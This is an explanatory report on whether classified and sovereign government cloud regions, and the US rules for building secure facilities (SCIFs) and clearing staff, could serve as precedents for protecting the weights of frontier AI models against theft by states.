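# Classified and sovereign government clouds as precedents for securely hosting frontier AI models

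## What a classified cloud region is and why it matters for AI models

Cloud companies rent out computing power from their own data centers, which they group into regions. Each region runs as a separate unit with its own services, and most serve anyone who opens an account. A classified region serves a government, has official approval to hold Secret or Top Secret information, and stays off the public internet. Amazon Web Services (AWS) opened the first in 2014 for US secrets, and Microsoft, Google and Oracle have since entered the same business. Other governments have commissioned sovereign clouds, in which a given state, or bodies under its law, controls the data, the staff and the operation.

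These clouds matter for AI because the companies that build the most capable models now face some of the same adversaries as intelligence agencies. Classified regions are the closest example of large commercial computing systems built with those adversaries in mind.

### What a thief would take

An AI model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model. A study of weight security by RAND (2024), a US research organization, cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Those models are old now, but a thief still avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model. The developer's monitoring and usage limits also do not apply to the stolen copy.

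A thief also needs the architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, but it is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and RAND thinks an attacker might infer it from the weights anyway. The weights of a frontier model, one at or near the highest level of capability at the time, run to terabytes. Copying that much data is easier to notice and block, which is one reason RAND chose to focus on weights. Guarding a copy of the weights has no value once the developer has published them.

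States have reasons to want frontier AI models. US officials have disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic both developed software able to break certain encryption standards that protect financial systems, communications and national security information (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). According to Lawfare's summary, an executive order of June 2, 2026, made protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries a stated aim of US AI policy.

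The best official evidence of how hard states are trying to obtain frontier AI capabilities concerns distillation, which means training one model on another's answers and does not require stealing weights. In a joint advisory of September 2026, three US security agencies (the NSA, CISA and FBI) accuse six companies based in China, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of sending millions of requests to American models through ordinary access routes and a gray market of proxies, then training their own systems on the answers. The agencies think the Chinese government likely knew. Tighter data center security would not have stopped this while the models were answering the public. The advisory is good evidence of demand for these capabilities, but it provides little evidence about attempts to steal weights.

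Other evidence bears more directly on model weights. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in 2026 that it expects to go on being "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities", and that state-backed actors might put pressure on staff after they join. It also reports, citing the Financial Times, that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and put parts of its offices behind turnstiles. RAND counted one certain case, and arguably a second, of a model getting out by 2024, and the press coverage it cites treated both as leaks. That count may be too low, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

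### RAND's five security levels

RAND grades the security of model weights by which attackers a system should be able to stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker the level should stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers; experienced ones making untargeted attacks |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | Individual professional hackers; capable groups making low-priority attempts |
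| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Criminal hacker groups, terrorist organizations, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| SL4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions in their standard operations | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, which can run more than 100 such operations a year |
| SL5 | The most capable institutions in their top-priority operations | The handful of operations to which the strongest states give priority |

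RAND describes its top level, SL5, more cautiously than the others. It says a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart its attacker, but only that one "could plausibly" claim this of a system at SL5. RAND's experts disagreed widely about security at this level. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system would ever seriously hinder a top state that had made the target a priority.

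In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3. The rating came from two people familiar with the matter (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*), so outsiders cannot check how the assessors reached it. It is consistent with Anthropic's risk report from that August, in which, according to Mehta, the company acknowledged that its security could not counter sophisticated insiders or government-backed hackers using advanced techniques.

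Classified clouds become relevant at SL5. Except for copies in production use, RAND would keep the weights on a completely isolated network, with protection equivalent to what the US government requires for its most closely held intelligence. In 2024, RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible". It expected reaching SL5 to require help from the national security community, and said some of the work might take years.

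### Secrets, regions and air gaps

The US government classifies information by how much harm its disclosure would do. Under the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), an official marks information Confidential if its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. Some intelligence is also designated Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI), which only people with specific approval may see.

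Under the order, officials may classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, produced it or had someone produce it. They can't classify a company's model weights solely because the weights are dangerous. The company could still protect them as if they were Top Secret, which is roughly what RAND proposes for SL5.

Cloud companies offer governments more than one degree of separation, and the names can be confusing. AWS GovCloud, which dates from 2011, holds only unclassified data, though its name may suggest a classified region. That data includes controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not classified. AWS keeps GovCloud physically apart from its other regions and on a separate network. Only vetted US citizens administer it, and AWS reviews each new customer to confirm that it is a US entity. GovCloud also meets Impact Level 5 on the Pentagon's scale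 of requirements for cloud services. But customers connect to it over the internet, at addresses that anyone can find but only GovCloud customers can use, and every account is linked to an ordinary AWS account for billing.

A classified region is air-gapped, meaning it has no network connection to the internet or to less protected systems. Defense One's *Amazon Offers 2nd Air-Gapped Cloud For Top-Secret Data* (2021) describes such a cloud as "shut off" from the rest of the internet. These regions are large, busy systems with users across the country, who connect over the government's own closed networks. The data centers of Amazon's second Top Secret region are more than 1,000 miles from the first complex in northern Virginia. To use Amazon's Secret Region, agencies outside the intelligence community need Secret-level network access and their own contract, according to ITPro's *AWS stores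 US spy agency data in Secret Region*. An air gap makes attacks harder but not impossible, and RAND includes digital access to air-gapped networks in its list of 38 ways to steal model weights.

### Accredited, authorized, cleared

A classified region needs separate approvals for its buildings, its systems and its people, but company announcements tend not to distinguish between them. Amazon, for instance, loosely calls its entire Top Secret cloud "accredited".

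Officials accredit a building or room to hold classified information. The most closely held intelligence must be kept in a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility (SCIF). An intelligence directive, ICD 705, governs these facilities. Builders may also have to add TEMPEST measures, which stop equipment from leaking information through electromagnetic or similar emissions.

An authorization to operate is one official's formal acceptance of the risk of running a particular computer system or cloud service. The directive for intelligence systems is ICD 503, and the Pentagon's requirements for cloud services that hold Secret information are called Impact Level 6, or IL6.

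A clearance is official approval to access classified information. Both a company and its staff need one.

Each approval takes time, so the measure to watch is lead time, the interval between the decision to have a protected capability and its approved use. Lead time depends heavily on where one starts counting. In 2026 AWS launched a cloud for defense contractors' Secret work, with a provisional authorization at IL6. An AWS executive said it would cut the time to set up a classified environment from months to days, according to Washington Technology's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads*. That estimate applies to a cleared contractor joining the existing service, whose launch followed a yearslong effort with two government agencies.

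### Three hosting tasks

"Hosting a frontier model securely" can refer to quite different tasks. RAND separates five settings where a developer must protect weights: training, research on trained models, the company's internal use, public access, and installation at another organization. Three tasks are enough to compare AI with classified clouds.

1. Running a finished model for government users. An air gap suits this task, because the users already work on closed networks and the model is a fixed set of files that staff can bring in and leave there.
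2. Running a model for the public. An air gap rules this out as companies now practise it, because customers send their requests over the internet.
3. Training and developing a model with its researchers at work. An air gap burdens this task without ruling it out, because the researchers, their data, their code and a very large number of chips would all have to come inside.

RAND did not think off-the-shelf products could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. It recommended developing special hardware with an interface so narrow that a model could answer outside requests while its weights stayed inside. If such devices worked well enough, serving the public might become compatible with very strong protection, though the system would no longer be strictly air-gapped.

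Model development is hard to secure mostly because of the people involved. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied security at both OpenAI and Anthropic, told the Financial Times that better protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks and restricting what employees can see. Mehta adds that such steps could slow efforts to improve models. RAND's experts disagreed about how far to restrict access. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people authorized to access them falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND itself thought that tighter software interfaces could ease the conflict considerably, since researchers who run experiments on a model do not always need to be able to read out its weights.

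A company can serve a model to officials from a classified region while it sells public access to the same model from a commercial region and trains the successor in a third place. The classified region then holds only one of several copies, and a thief will go for whichever is easiest to reach.

### The argument from precedent

The case for treating classified clouds as a model for AI security comes down to three premises and a conclusion.

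1. Cloud companies have already built hardened, air-gapped clouds for states.
2. The measures that protect state secrets in those clouds would also protect the weights of a frontier model.
3. A developer or a government could have those measures in place in time, once it saw the need.
4. So frontier weights could move into such a cloud when needed.

The first premise is well documented. Besides Amazon's regions, another example is the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), under which the Pentagon contracted with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in December 2022. JWCC covers unclassified, Secret and Top Secret work, according to the department's chief information officer, quoted in *Department Names Vendors to Provide Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability* (Lopez, 2022).

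The second premise holds only if AI models and classified regions face similar attackers, which is plausible, and if a working AI model resembles the data and software that classified regions were built to hold. How closely the model resembles them depends on which of the three tasks it is doing.

Whether the third premise's "in time" condition is met depends as much on the amount of warning a developer has as on the lead time. The developer might rent space in a region that officials have already approved and that has enough suitable idle chips, or it might have to wait for someone to build and approve a new region. The premise could hold in the first case and fail in the second.

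## Buildings: what it takes to accredit a data center for secrets

A government that can't rent space in an existing classified region has to build one. For the most closely held intelligence, that means an accredited sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF) that meets Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 705. ICD 705, *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), is a short directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which heads the US intelligence community. A much longer manual, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021), gives the practical detail.

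To get a data center accredited, a company needs a government sponsor, usually through a contract, according to Adamo Security's vendor guide *An overview of what’s required for the construction of a SCIF*. An AI developer that only wants to protect its own weights may have no sponsor. It could still build to the same specification and have its own chief security officer approve the result, as *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes, but the government would not count the building as a SCIF.

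### Before construction starts

The head of an intelligence agency can accredit a SCIF or delegate that power to an accrediting official. Under the specification, owners should coordinate their security plans with the official before they design the building, order materials or sign contracts. The official must then approve the design concept, the construction security plan and the final design before work on the SCIF starts.

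The construction security plan exists because a secure room is easiest to compromise while its walls are still open. A site security manager writes the plan, and the accrediting official must approve it before the owner can award the building contract. The plan covers who may enter the site, how guards check them, and who may handle the drawings. Guards may search people at random and inspect vehicles. The manager inspects the site throughout the project and has three business days to report any departure from the plan.

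Inside the United States, American companies should do the construction work, preferably with US citizens, though they may also employ permanent residents and some other protected groups. The plan must include extra safeguards for any workers who are not citizens. Officials have considered limiting the work to citizens. Asked about this in March 2026 at the National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee, where agencies and contractors discuss security rules, ODNI's representative could not say whether it was still the aim (NISPPAC 2026). The rules are stricter abroad. In countries where the technical threat is high, Americans with Top Secret clearances must do the finishing work, and owners must follow separate rules for buying, shipping and storing building materials.

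A TEMPEST specialist also reviews the plans, because an eavesdropper with good equipment may be able to recover data from the faint signals that computers and cables emit. The specialist decides whether the building needs countermeasures, and the designers must include them as far as practicable. There may be too few specialists. In the minutes of NISPPAC (2024), a Northrop Grumman representative doubted whether the government could staff these posts. Six months later, the CIA told the committee that it avoids part of the problem by accrediting spaces without TEMPEST testing if companies build them to its standards, according to NISPPAC's *Public Meeting Report for the 74th Meeting* (2025).

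### Walls, shielding and alarms

A SCIF's perimeter includes its walls, floor, ceiling, doors and windows, and every hole for a duct, pipe or cable. The basic wall has three layers of ordinary gypsum board on studs, with sound-absorbing fill between the studs. The builder seals and finishes it from the true floor to the true ceiling. Existing brick or concrete walls are acceptable if they are equally solid. Some SCIFs also need steel mesh or plywood inside the wall to slow down a break-in.

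Whether a SCIF needs the stronger wall depends on how its users store classified material. Closed storage requires them to lock everything in approved safes when they leave, while open storage allows material to stay out. A data center can't lock its running servers in safes every evening, so it will almost always need approval for open storage.

Guards must respond to an alarm within 15 minutes at a closed-storage SCIF and within five minutes at an open-storage one. The five-minute limit rises to 15 if the site has "security in depth", meaning outer layers of protection that make guards more likely to notice an intruder before he reaches the SCIF. A fence with a controlled gate can be enough. Security in depth also lets the builder use the basic wall. Large data center sites often have fences and gates already, so they should be able to meet this part of the standard fairly easily.

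Soundproofing should be manageable too. It is meant to keep conversations from being overheard outside, so if an official designates a hall as a place where nobody may discuss secrets, its doors don't have to meet the acoustic requirement.

Radio shielding is harder to predict. The TEMPEST specialist orders it where a SCIF processes information electronically and its signals would still be too strong at the edge of the area the owner controls. A hall in the middle of a large guarded site might therefore need less shielding than the same hall beside a public road.

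### Inspection, accreditation and ways around the standard

Once the enclosure is complete, the owner has to show that it works. The builder DAVIS Construction (2025) says the accreditation package includes shielding reports, drawings of the building as built, radio test results and grounding plans. It warns owners to schedule time for repairs in case the shielding fails its test. The official must accredit the SCIF before any intelligence may enter it.

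Under the specification, an accrediting official may accept an unusual design if it protects at least as well as the standard one, but may not accept substitutes for certain tested equipment, such as approved combination locks. This flexibility matters for AI halls because the specification was written mostly for rooms where people work.

A senior official other than the accrediting official can also waive requirements if the agency documents a mission need. This would be the obvious route for a government in a hurry, but the directive sets no deadline for deciding on a waiver, and other agencies have no automatic right to use a SCIF that has one. Owners also need a waiver to exceed the standard, so a developer that wanted an official SCIF with protections beyond ICD 705 would have to request one.

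One category of secure room, the "temporary secure working area", needs no special construction. Officials may use it for fewer than 40 hours a month. Nobody may store intelligence there, so it is unsuitable for a model that has to stay loaded on its servers.

### What Secret-level space requires instead

ICD 705 applies to compartmented intelligence. For ordinary classified work, the most common secure space is the Pentagon's open storage area, according to the Security Industry Association's *Modernizing the Secure Area* (2026). These areas have reinforced walls, heavy doors, special locks and alarms, much like SCIFs. The main difference is that SCIFs must also keep radio emissions from escaping.

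Since January 2026, contractors have been able to approve their own open storage areas if they follow procedures set by the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which oversees security at most contractors. This can make approval much quicker, because a company building Secret-level rooms could avoid waiting for an official to approve each one. An industry representative told NISPPAC (2026) that the change had gone live, and early reports were very positive, according to the transcript.

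Cloud companies have sometimes met a higher standard than Secret information alone requires. When Microsoft announced in March 2020 that its Secret regions had passed their security reviews, it described them as having "facilities at ICD 705" (Microsoft's *Azure Government Secret accredited at DoD IL6, ICD 503* (2020)). Microsoft probably chose that standard because it wanted intelligence agencies as customers, and the announcement lists them among the regions' users.

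### From a secure office to an AI hall

Most experience with secure rooms is with small ones. The private sector has more than ten thousand secure areas, and the Security Industry Association says they typically look like ordinary offices, meeting rooms and laboratories. Microsoft's regions are evidence that whole data centers can meet ICD 705, but its announcement doesn't give their size or construction time.

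Size affects some parts of accreditation more than others. A hall with 100 times the floor area of a small office, and the same shape, has only ten times the length of wall. But the floor and ceiling are also part of the perimeter, and each is 100 times larger. If the TEMPEST specialist wants shielding on every side, most of it will go in the floor and ceiling. The hall still needs only one main door and one accrediting official, so the paperwork should grow much less than the building.

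Power and cooling cause more trouble because both have to cross the perimeter. National Counterintelligence and Security Center guidance is to keep openings to a minimum and bring electricity in at a single point. But data center engineers usually want at least two separate power feeds, so that one failure doesn't shut down the hall. Because the wording for the single entry point is "should" rather than "must", the official has some room to agree to a second one.

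Cooling an AI hall with liquid changes which rules matter. Air cooling needs large ducts, and any duct opening above 96 square inches (about ten inches by ten) generally needs steel bars or a grille to keep people out. Liquid cooling needs less air but more pipes. A metal pipe can carry electrical signals out of the building, so the TEMPEST specialist may ask for grounding or a non-conductive section. These measures aren't especially difficult if the designers know about them in advance, but adding them later means cutting into a perimeter that has already passed its tests. Because power needs keep growing, owners may also install and cap spare conduits for future cables, which is an inexpensive precaution.

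Dense racks of AI chips complicate the TEMPEST review. DAVIS Construction notes that reviewers look at where equipment sits, which paths signals take, and what gives off emissions. A new generation of chips could change all three. One option is to shield the racks themselves, as the draft SL5 standard proposes for machines that handle weights. The room would then matter less, but technicians would have to open and close a shielded cabinet for each repair.

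A small SCIF might keep the same computers for years, but parts in a large AI cluster fail all the time, and its owner will want to replace all the chips after a few years. Everyone who does this work must be cleared or escorted, and the parts they remove may have to stay in the facility.

That can become expensive with storage drives. Contractors told NISPPAC in 2025 that they had no approved way to clean solid-state drives after a spill, which is when classified data ends up on a system not approved to hold it. They said a spill could cost millions of dollars. By March 2026 the Department of Energy had settled on its own procedures, but DCSA held that the agency that owns the data decides whether to allow a technical fix or insist on destroying the drives. An operator can plan for routine drive replacement, unlike a spill, but the operator of an AI hall would still be unwise to assume that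 it can return faulty drives under warranty.

These problems matter most for training. Running a finished model for government users takes comparatively little hardware, and the operator needs to make few changes to the hall once the model is running. Training needs the biggest halls, the most power and the most frequent changes, so a standard designed for offices suits it least.

An air-gapped data center cannot serve the public, but ICD 705 does not forbid every outside connection. Its specification includes a chapter on unclassified phones and computers inside SCIFs. A company could therefore give a hall that serves the public the same walls, guards and shielding as a SCIF. This would protect the weights against burglars and eavesdroppers, but not against hackers who come in over the network.

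### How long it takes and what it costs

Published estimates of construction and accreditation time are rough. An industry representative complained to NISPPAC in March 2026 that accreditation was taking 12 to 18 months. Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore's *Leasing SCIF Space* (2025), an alert from the law firm Holland & Knight, gives the same range for accreditation alone and says it may get longer as demand rises. *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026), from the real-estate firm Cushman & Wakefield, estimates 12 to 24 months or longer for planning, construction and accreditation together.

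These figures fit together only if much of the accreditation overlaps with construction. That is plausible, since the accrediting official is involved from the concept stage, but none of the three sources specifies the starting point for its estimate. They also don't give project sizes, so we can't tell whether the estimates apply to a small office or a data hall, and they don't cite audits or contract records. The contractors and the real-estate firm both had some reason to emphasize delay, because the contractors were arguing for faster approvals at the time and the firm was advising clients not to put off building. The estimate of 12 to 24 months is for secure space in general, without the extra power and cooling for a new AI hall, so for such a hall it is better treated as a likely minimum than as a forecast.

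There is even less evidence on cost. A facilities security manager at Honeywell Aerospace, writing for the Security Industry Association, says a space that complies with ICD 705 costs "several times" as much as a traditional office. That multiple shouldn't carry over to an AI hall, because most of the money there goes on chips, power and cooling rather than on walls and furniture, as it does in an office. Secure construction would probably add a much smaller percentage to the total, though a large amount in dollars.

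### New building or conversion

Converting an existing data center is sometimes the quick option. The building already has power, cooling and probably a fence, and its concrete walls may meet the specification without changes.

Shielding makes conversions slow. Builders have to install it in the walls, ceilings and doors, and Stolley and colleagues warn that this can cost more than a complete rebuild. They also assume that the occupants will have to move out during the work. An industry representative told NISPPAC that companies often have no spare secure space to move into, and asked the government to help find an alternative to demolishing and rebuilding walls. For an AI developer, moving out would mean switching off a very expensive cluster for months or finding another one.

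An older building could also contain a hidden device, because its original builders worked without a construction security plan. To address this risk abroad, the specification requires owners to demolish as much as possible of any space that lacks Secret-level controls before extending a SCIF into it.

Taking over space that is already secure is much faster. If a SCIF has lost its accreditation but the owner has kept it under Secret-level controls for less than a year, officials may re-accredit it to its original standard after inspecting it and reviewing updated paperwork (ODNI's *ICS 705-2*). A SCIF that never lost its accreditation is even better. If it is already approved for open storage, a compartment inside it needs little more than a private room with access control on the door. A government could put a finished model in a separate locked room of an existing classified data center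 with hardly any construction, but only if the room has the power, cooling and chips to run it.

Extra money can speed up work on a new hall only so much, because the steps have to happen in order. The table's middle column comes from the official rules and the builders' guidance, and the right-hand column is an inference from what those sources leave open.

| Step | What has to come first | What can happen at the same time |
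|---|---|---|
| Award the building contract | A sponsor and an approved construction security plan | Design work; clearing future staff |
| Build the SCIF | Approval of the concept and the final design | Bringing power to the site; ordering chips; preparing the computer system's own approval |
| Test the shielding | A complete enclosure, including its pipes and cables | Training the operators |
| Accredit the SCIF | Test results, final drawings and any repairs | Installing and testing servers without secret data |
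| Bring in intelligence | Accreditation | Nothing that would save time |

Stolley and colleagues expected supply delays for vault doors, special seals and the foil that blocks radio signals. An owner can order these early, but should first agree the security plans with the accrediting official, or risk buying the wrong ones. Prefabricated rooms may save time, but according to the specification, manufacturers' claims about them may not be accurate.

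A private developer could load its weights without the final wait for accreditation, since they aren't classified and the law doesn't forbid it. But builders and inspectors would still be going in and out, and nobody would yet know whether the shielding worked.

### Rules that changed in 2025 and 2026

Anyone planning a SCIF now also has to guess what the next standard will require. Under the 2010 directive, an older SCIF could keep operating under the standard that applied when it was last accredited. But in January 2025 the Director of National Intelligence ordered every SCIF in the country to meet ICD 705 by the end of 2028. Some agencies had little to do, such as the Department of Homeland Security, which had told NISPPAC two months earlier that all 204 of its SCIFs already complied. Contractors with older rooms faced large bills and had until the end of 2025 to produce compliance plans.

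ODNI then announced in May 2025 that it would revise all 14 chapters of the technical specification. That autumn, Stolley and colleagues wrote as if the new rules were already in force and expected the heavier shielding to make many existing SCIFs start from scratch, but contractors were still waiting for the revised standard in March 2026. On May 4 the National Counterintelligence and Security Center withdrew the demand for compliance plans, which left contractors without a uniform deadline, according to Cushman & Wakefield. As of mid-2026 the 2021 specification still applied, a revision was pending, and the center had made clear that existing SCIFs would not be exempt.

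The revision could well require more shielding. Officials are developing a tool to assess TEMPEST risk, and contractors complained to NISPPAC that it tended to rate everything as high risk. An owner who builds an AI hall to the 2021 specification may have to reopen its walls within a few years, but waiting for the new specification would delay the project. Adding extra shielding now seems the sensible compromise for a hall that will cost billions anyway, provided the agency grants the waiver that an official SCIF needs to exceed the standard.

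Congress has meanwhile made it easier to share secure space. The defense authorization act for 2025 set up a pilot program in which small contractors and universities can do Secret and Top Secret work on a commercial provider's systems without building their own secure facilities. DCSA has since announced a version that stores no data at the user's site and connects the site to cloud services under a single authorization. This could give a small team of researchers or evaluators a secure place to access a model, but it doesn't add data center space for running one.

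## People: clearing companies, operators and researchers

Once a data hall is built, only approved people can work in it. The US government approves the company first and then its staff, and an AI developer new to classified work would have to go through both processes.

### Clearing the company

A facility clearance covers a company rather than a building, so even a company that keeps no classified material on its own site needs one. DCSA calls such companies "non-possessing", according to *Industrial Security* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress. This category could suit an AI developer, since its engineers might work inside a cloud provider's classified region without the developer building its own SCIF.

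Federal rules don't let a company apply for its own facility clearance, as Jones explains in *Getting a Facility Clearance*. A government agency or a cleared contractor must sponsor the company and show that it needs access to classified information. Protecting its own model weights doesn't qualify as such a need, so an AI developer needs a customer with classified work.

DCSA then reviews the company's foreign ownership and influence. If it finds a problem, it can require safeguards, such as an agreement that keeps a foreign investor away from the classified business. In March 2026, contractors told NISPPAC that the ownership form's question about agreements with foreign persons was so broad that answering it took months of internal coordination. An AI company with customers and investors around the world would probably have many such agreements to report.

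The company's top manager and security officer also need personal clearances at the level the company is seeking, so a full Top Secret facility clearance can take as long as the slowest of those personal clearances.

DCSA doesn't publish processing times for facility clearances. According to Jones, it handles roughly 1,500 to 1,700 packages a year and was returning 67 percent of them as incomplete in late 2025. *How to Sponsor an Employee for a Clearance* puts the rejection rate for initial packages at 70 percent in March 2023. If the two figures measure the same thing, the packages have hardly improved.

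In its June 2026 plan, DCSA (2026) set a target of 14 days for 90 percent of cases, including the ownership review, and 30 days for the rest. It targeted another 45 days on average for ownership safeguards. These periods start when DCSA receives a package, so they exclude the months a company may spend preparing one. According to DCSA's *NISP Notification*, the agency stops issuing facility clearances when government funding lapses, except for exempted work.

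### Clearing a person

A personal clearance has three stages. The applicant fills in a long questionnaire (initiation), investigators check the applicant's background, and an adjudicator decides whether to grant access. Top Secret cases get a deeper investigation than Secret ones.

Until 2026 the government usually reported the average time for the fastest 90 percent of cases. It has now begun to report the average for all cases.

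| Group and period | Measure | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors, October to December 2025 | Fastest 90% | 156 days | 227 days |
| Contractors, reported in September 2026 | All cases | 197 days | 243 days |
| Whole executive branch, October to December 2025 | Fastest 90% | 92 days | 205 days |
| Whole executive branch, April to June 2026 (projected) | Fastest 90% | 82 days | 146 days |
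| Government target | End to end | 40 days | 75 days |

The first row comes from *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026), an article on ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, and the second from the site's later report on DCSA's figures. The others come from the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) by the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body in charge of reforming the system. The council's categories are slightly wider than Secret and Top Secret.

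The contractor rows are the relevant ones for an AI company. In late 2025, on the same measure, contractors waited 22 days longer than the executive branch as a whole for Top Secret clearances and 64 days longer for Secret clearances.

It is harder to tell whether contractors' waits grew during 2026, because some of the apparent increase comes from the new measure. ClearanceJobs warns against comparing it directly with the old one. Investigations clearly got faster. On the fastest-90-percent measure, Top Secret-level investigations across the government fell from 157 days in the summer of 2025 to 67 days in the spring of 2026.

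But the faster investigations increased the adjudicators' backlog. Between the end of September 2025 and February 2026, the number of contractor cases waiting for a decision rose from 1,600 to 3,000 for Top Secret and from 4,200 to 9,100 for Secret, according to DCSA's slides for NISPPAC. DCSA expected a significant improvement by the next quarter. In the September figures, adjudication was the longest stage, taking 126 of the 243 days for Top Secret and 117 of the 197 for Secret.

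The backlog of investigations is also growing again. It rose from 98,000 cases in January 2026 to over 152,000 in the spring, according to the council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). The main report for the same quarter gives a figure of 121,000. Both documents attribute the growth to rising demand and to follow-up work on people who already hold clearances.

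GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) found that more than 60 percent of the clearance data it reviewed from fiscal year 2024 was inaccurate or incomplete, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on any single figure.

Automation may eventually shorten the wait. DCSA said in June 2026 that AI was cutting background checks from "months to hours" (DiMolfetta, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, 2026). Three months later, the average contractor was still waiting more than six months for a Secret clearance, so AI had not yet sped up the whole process.

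People who handle sensitive compartmented information (SCI) need a further approval, in which an agency nominates them and briefs them on the rules. Contractors have complained for more than a year about delays at this step. A Pentagon official told NISPPAC that an Air Force pilot program cut processing times by 60 to 80 percent and recovered about $100 million a year in lost billable work. A cut that large suggests that much of the delay was administrative and that other agencies could avoid it too.

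### Interim clearances and transfers

The council estimates that about 80 percent of people start work after a preliminary check, without waiting for the final decision. For the more sensitive positions, that check took an average of 24 days in the spring of 2026. Only some agencies report these figures. A new employee may also spend months on unclassified tasks before seeing any secrets.

An interim clearance gives temporary access to classified information while the investigation continues. It is most useful for Secret work. Operators of a Top Secret cloud typically also need SCI eligibility, which an interim clearance doesn't provide by itself.

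Someone who already has a clearance can move much faster. The council reports that transfers within the Pentagon take up to two days. There is no equally reliable figure for moves between intelligence agencies. According to GAO, a 2023 review by the intelligence community's inspector general found that several agencies didn't record clearance times accurately and calculated them in different ways. ODNI is building a system to help agencies exchange vetting records.

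Contractors complained in September 2026 that an open alert from automated monitoring of a person can stop even an otherwise quick transfer to a new contract or program, and that they had no reliable timeline for resolving these alerts.

### Staff rules in the Pentagon's cloud contract

The Department of Defense's *Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability Performance Work Statement* sets out the clearances required under JWCC, the Pentagon's 2022 cloud contract. A provider needed at least an interim Top Secret facility clearance when it won the contract. Staff who run Secret services need a Secret clearance, while those who run Top Secret services or manage the contract need a Top Secret clearance with SCI access. The level for advisers, trainers and people who support portable equipment depends on the work.

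Staff had to hold an interim or final clearance on the day the contract started, and their replacements should have one too, so a company could not wait until it had won the contract to clear its people. Providers must also keep the services running at all hours, and covering one post around the clock takes about five people, allowing for leave and training.

The work statement requires staff to be US citizens "or as prescribed" in a separate cybersecurity plan, which leaves some room for exceptions. The general rules for contractors leave very little room, though a foreign national with rare and urgently needed skills can sometimes get limited access to classified information, up to Secret only.

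### Fifty operators and five hundred researchers

The citizenship rule is a much bigger problem for AI research than for running a cloud. MacroPolo, a US think tank, studied researchers who had papers accepted in 2022 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of those working at American institutions, 37 percent earned their first degree in the United States, 38 percent in China and the other quarter elsewhere.

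The share of foreign nationals may differ from 63 percent, because many researchers who studied abroad have since become US citizens, while some foreign nationals took their first degree in America. The sample also includes university researchers, so a company's staff could have a different mix. But the share who can't get a clearance is likely to be large.

Suppose a developer wants to move a model into a Top Secret region. In one case it only has to run the finished model for government users, with 50 operators, enough to cover ten posts around the clock. In the other it moves development inside as well, with 500 researchers. The example makes these assumptions:

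- The company already has a sponsor and a facility clearance.
- Nobody has a personal clearance yet, and everyone eligible applies on the same day.
- All the operators are US citizens, because the company recruited them for this work.
- Forty percent of the researchers are not citizens and get no exception.
- The government approves 98 percent of applicants, the rate for clearance applications and reinvestigations that a Pentagon official gave NISPPAC.

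| | Operators | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Staff needed | 50 | 500 |
| Ineligible because of citizenship | 0 | 200 |
| Applicants | 50 | 300 |
| Approved | 49 | 294 |
| Average wait | 243 days | 243 days |
| Staff who can't move inside | 1 | 206 |

Both groups wait about eight months on average, plus any delay in getting SCI access. After that, the operator team is nearly complete, but the research team is missing two-fifths of its members. About 368 researchers could move if a quarter were ineligible, and 196 could if 60 percent were.

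The 40 percent figure is a guess, and the 98 percent figure may be too high for this group. The 98 percent figure covers people whose employers chose to put them forward, and AI researchers with family or past jobs abroad could face longer investigations and more refusals.

Some clearances also take much longer than the average. The company could probably start a service with 40 of its 50 operators cleared, but a delay in clearing one researcher with rare knowledge might hold up a whole project.

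A government that needed these applicants cleared quickly could process them first. This is feasible, since 300 cases would have been a tenth of the contractor Top Secret cases awaiting a decision in February 2026, though it would delay other applicants. Faster processing would not make any of the 200 foreign nationals eligible.

Cleared operators can be found faster, because a cloud company that already runs a classified region employs them. Some of them could run the model, and the developer might then need to clear only a few engineers who know how it works. This shortcut is less likely to work for researchers, because a cleared systems administrator can't take over training a frontier model.

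Clearing people early is also difficult, because federal rules forbid contractors to build up a reserve of cleared staff beyond what their work requires. A company can submit a recruit's application before the person joins, but the job must begin within 45 days of approval, according to *How to Sponsor an Employee for a Clearance*. To have hundreds of cleared researchers ready, a developer would need enough classified work for all of them, or a change in the rules.

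### Government or private vetting

Since the weights aren't classified, a developer could do its own vetting instead. This would also be the only option for staff who serve a model to the public and have no connection to government work.

Government vetters can check police and intelligence records, which companies can't buy access to. These records matter most against the false identities that Anthropic expects some applicants to use, because a foreign intelligence service can prepare for a careful employer's reference calls and degree checks.

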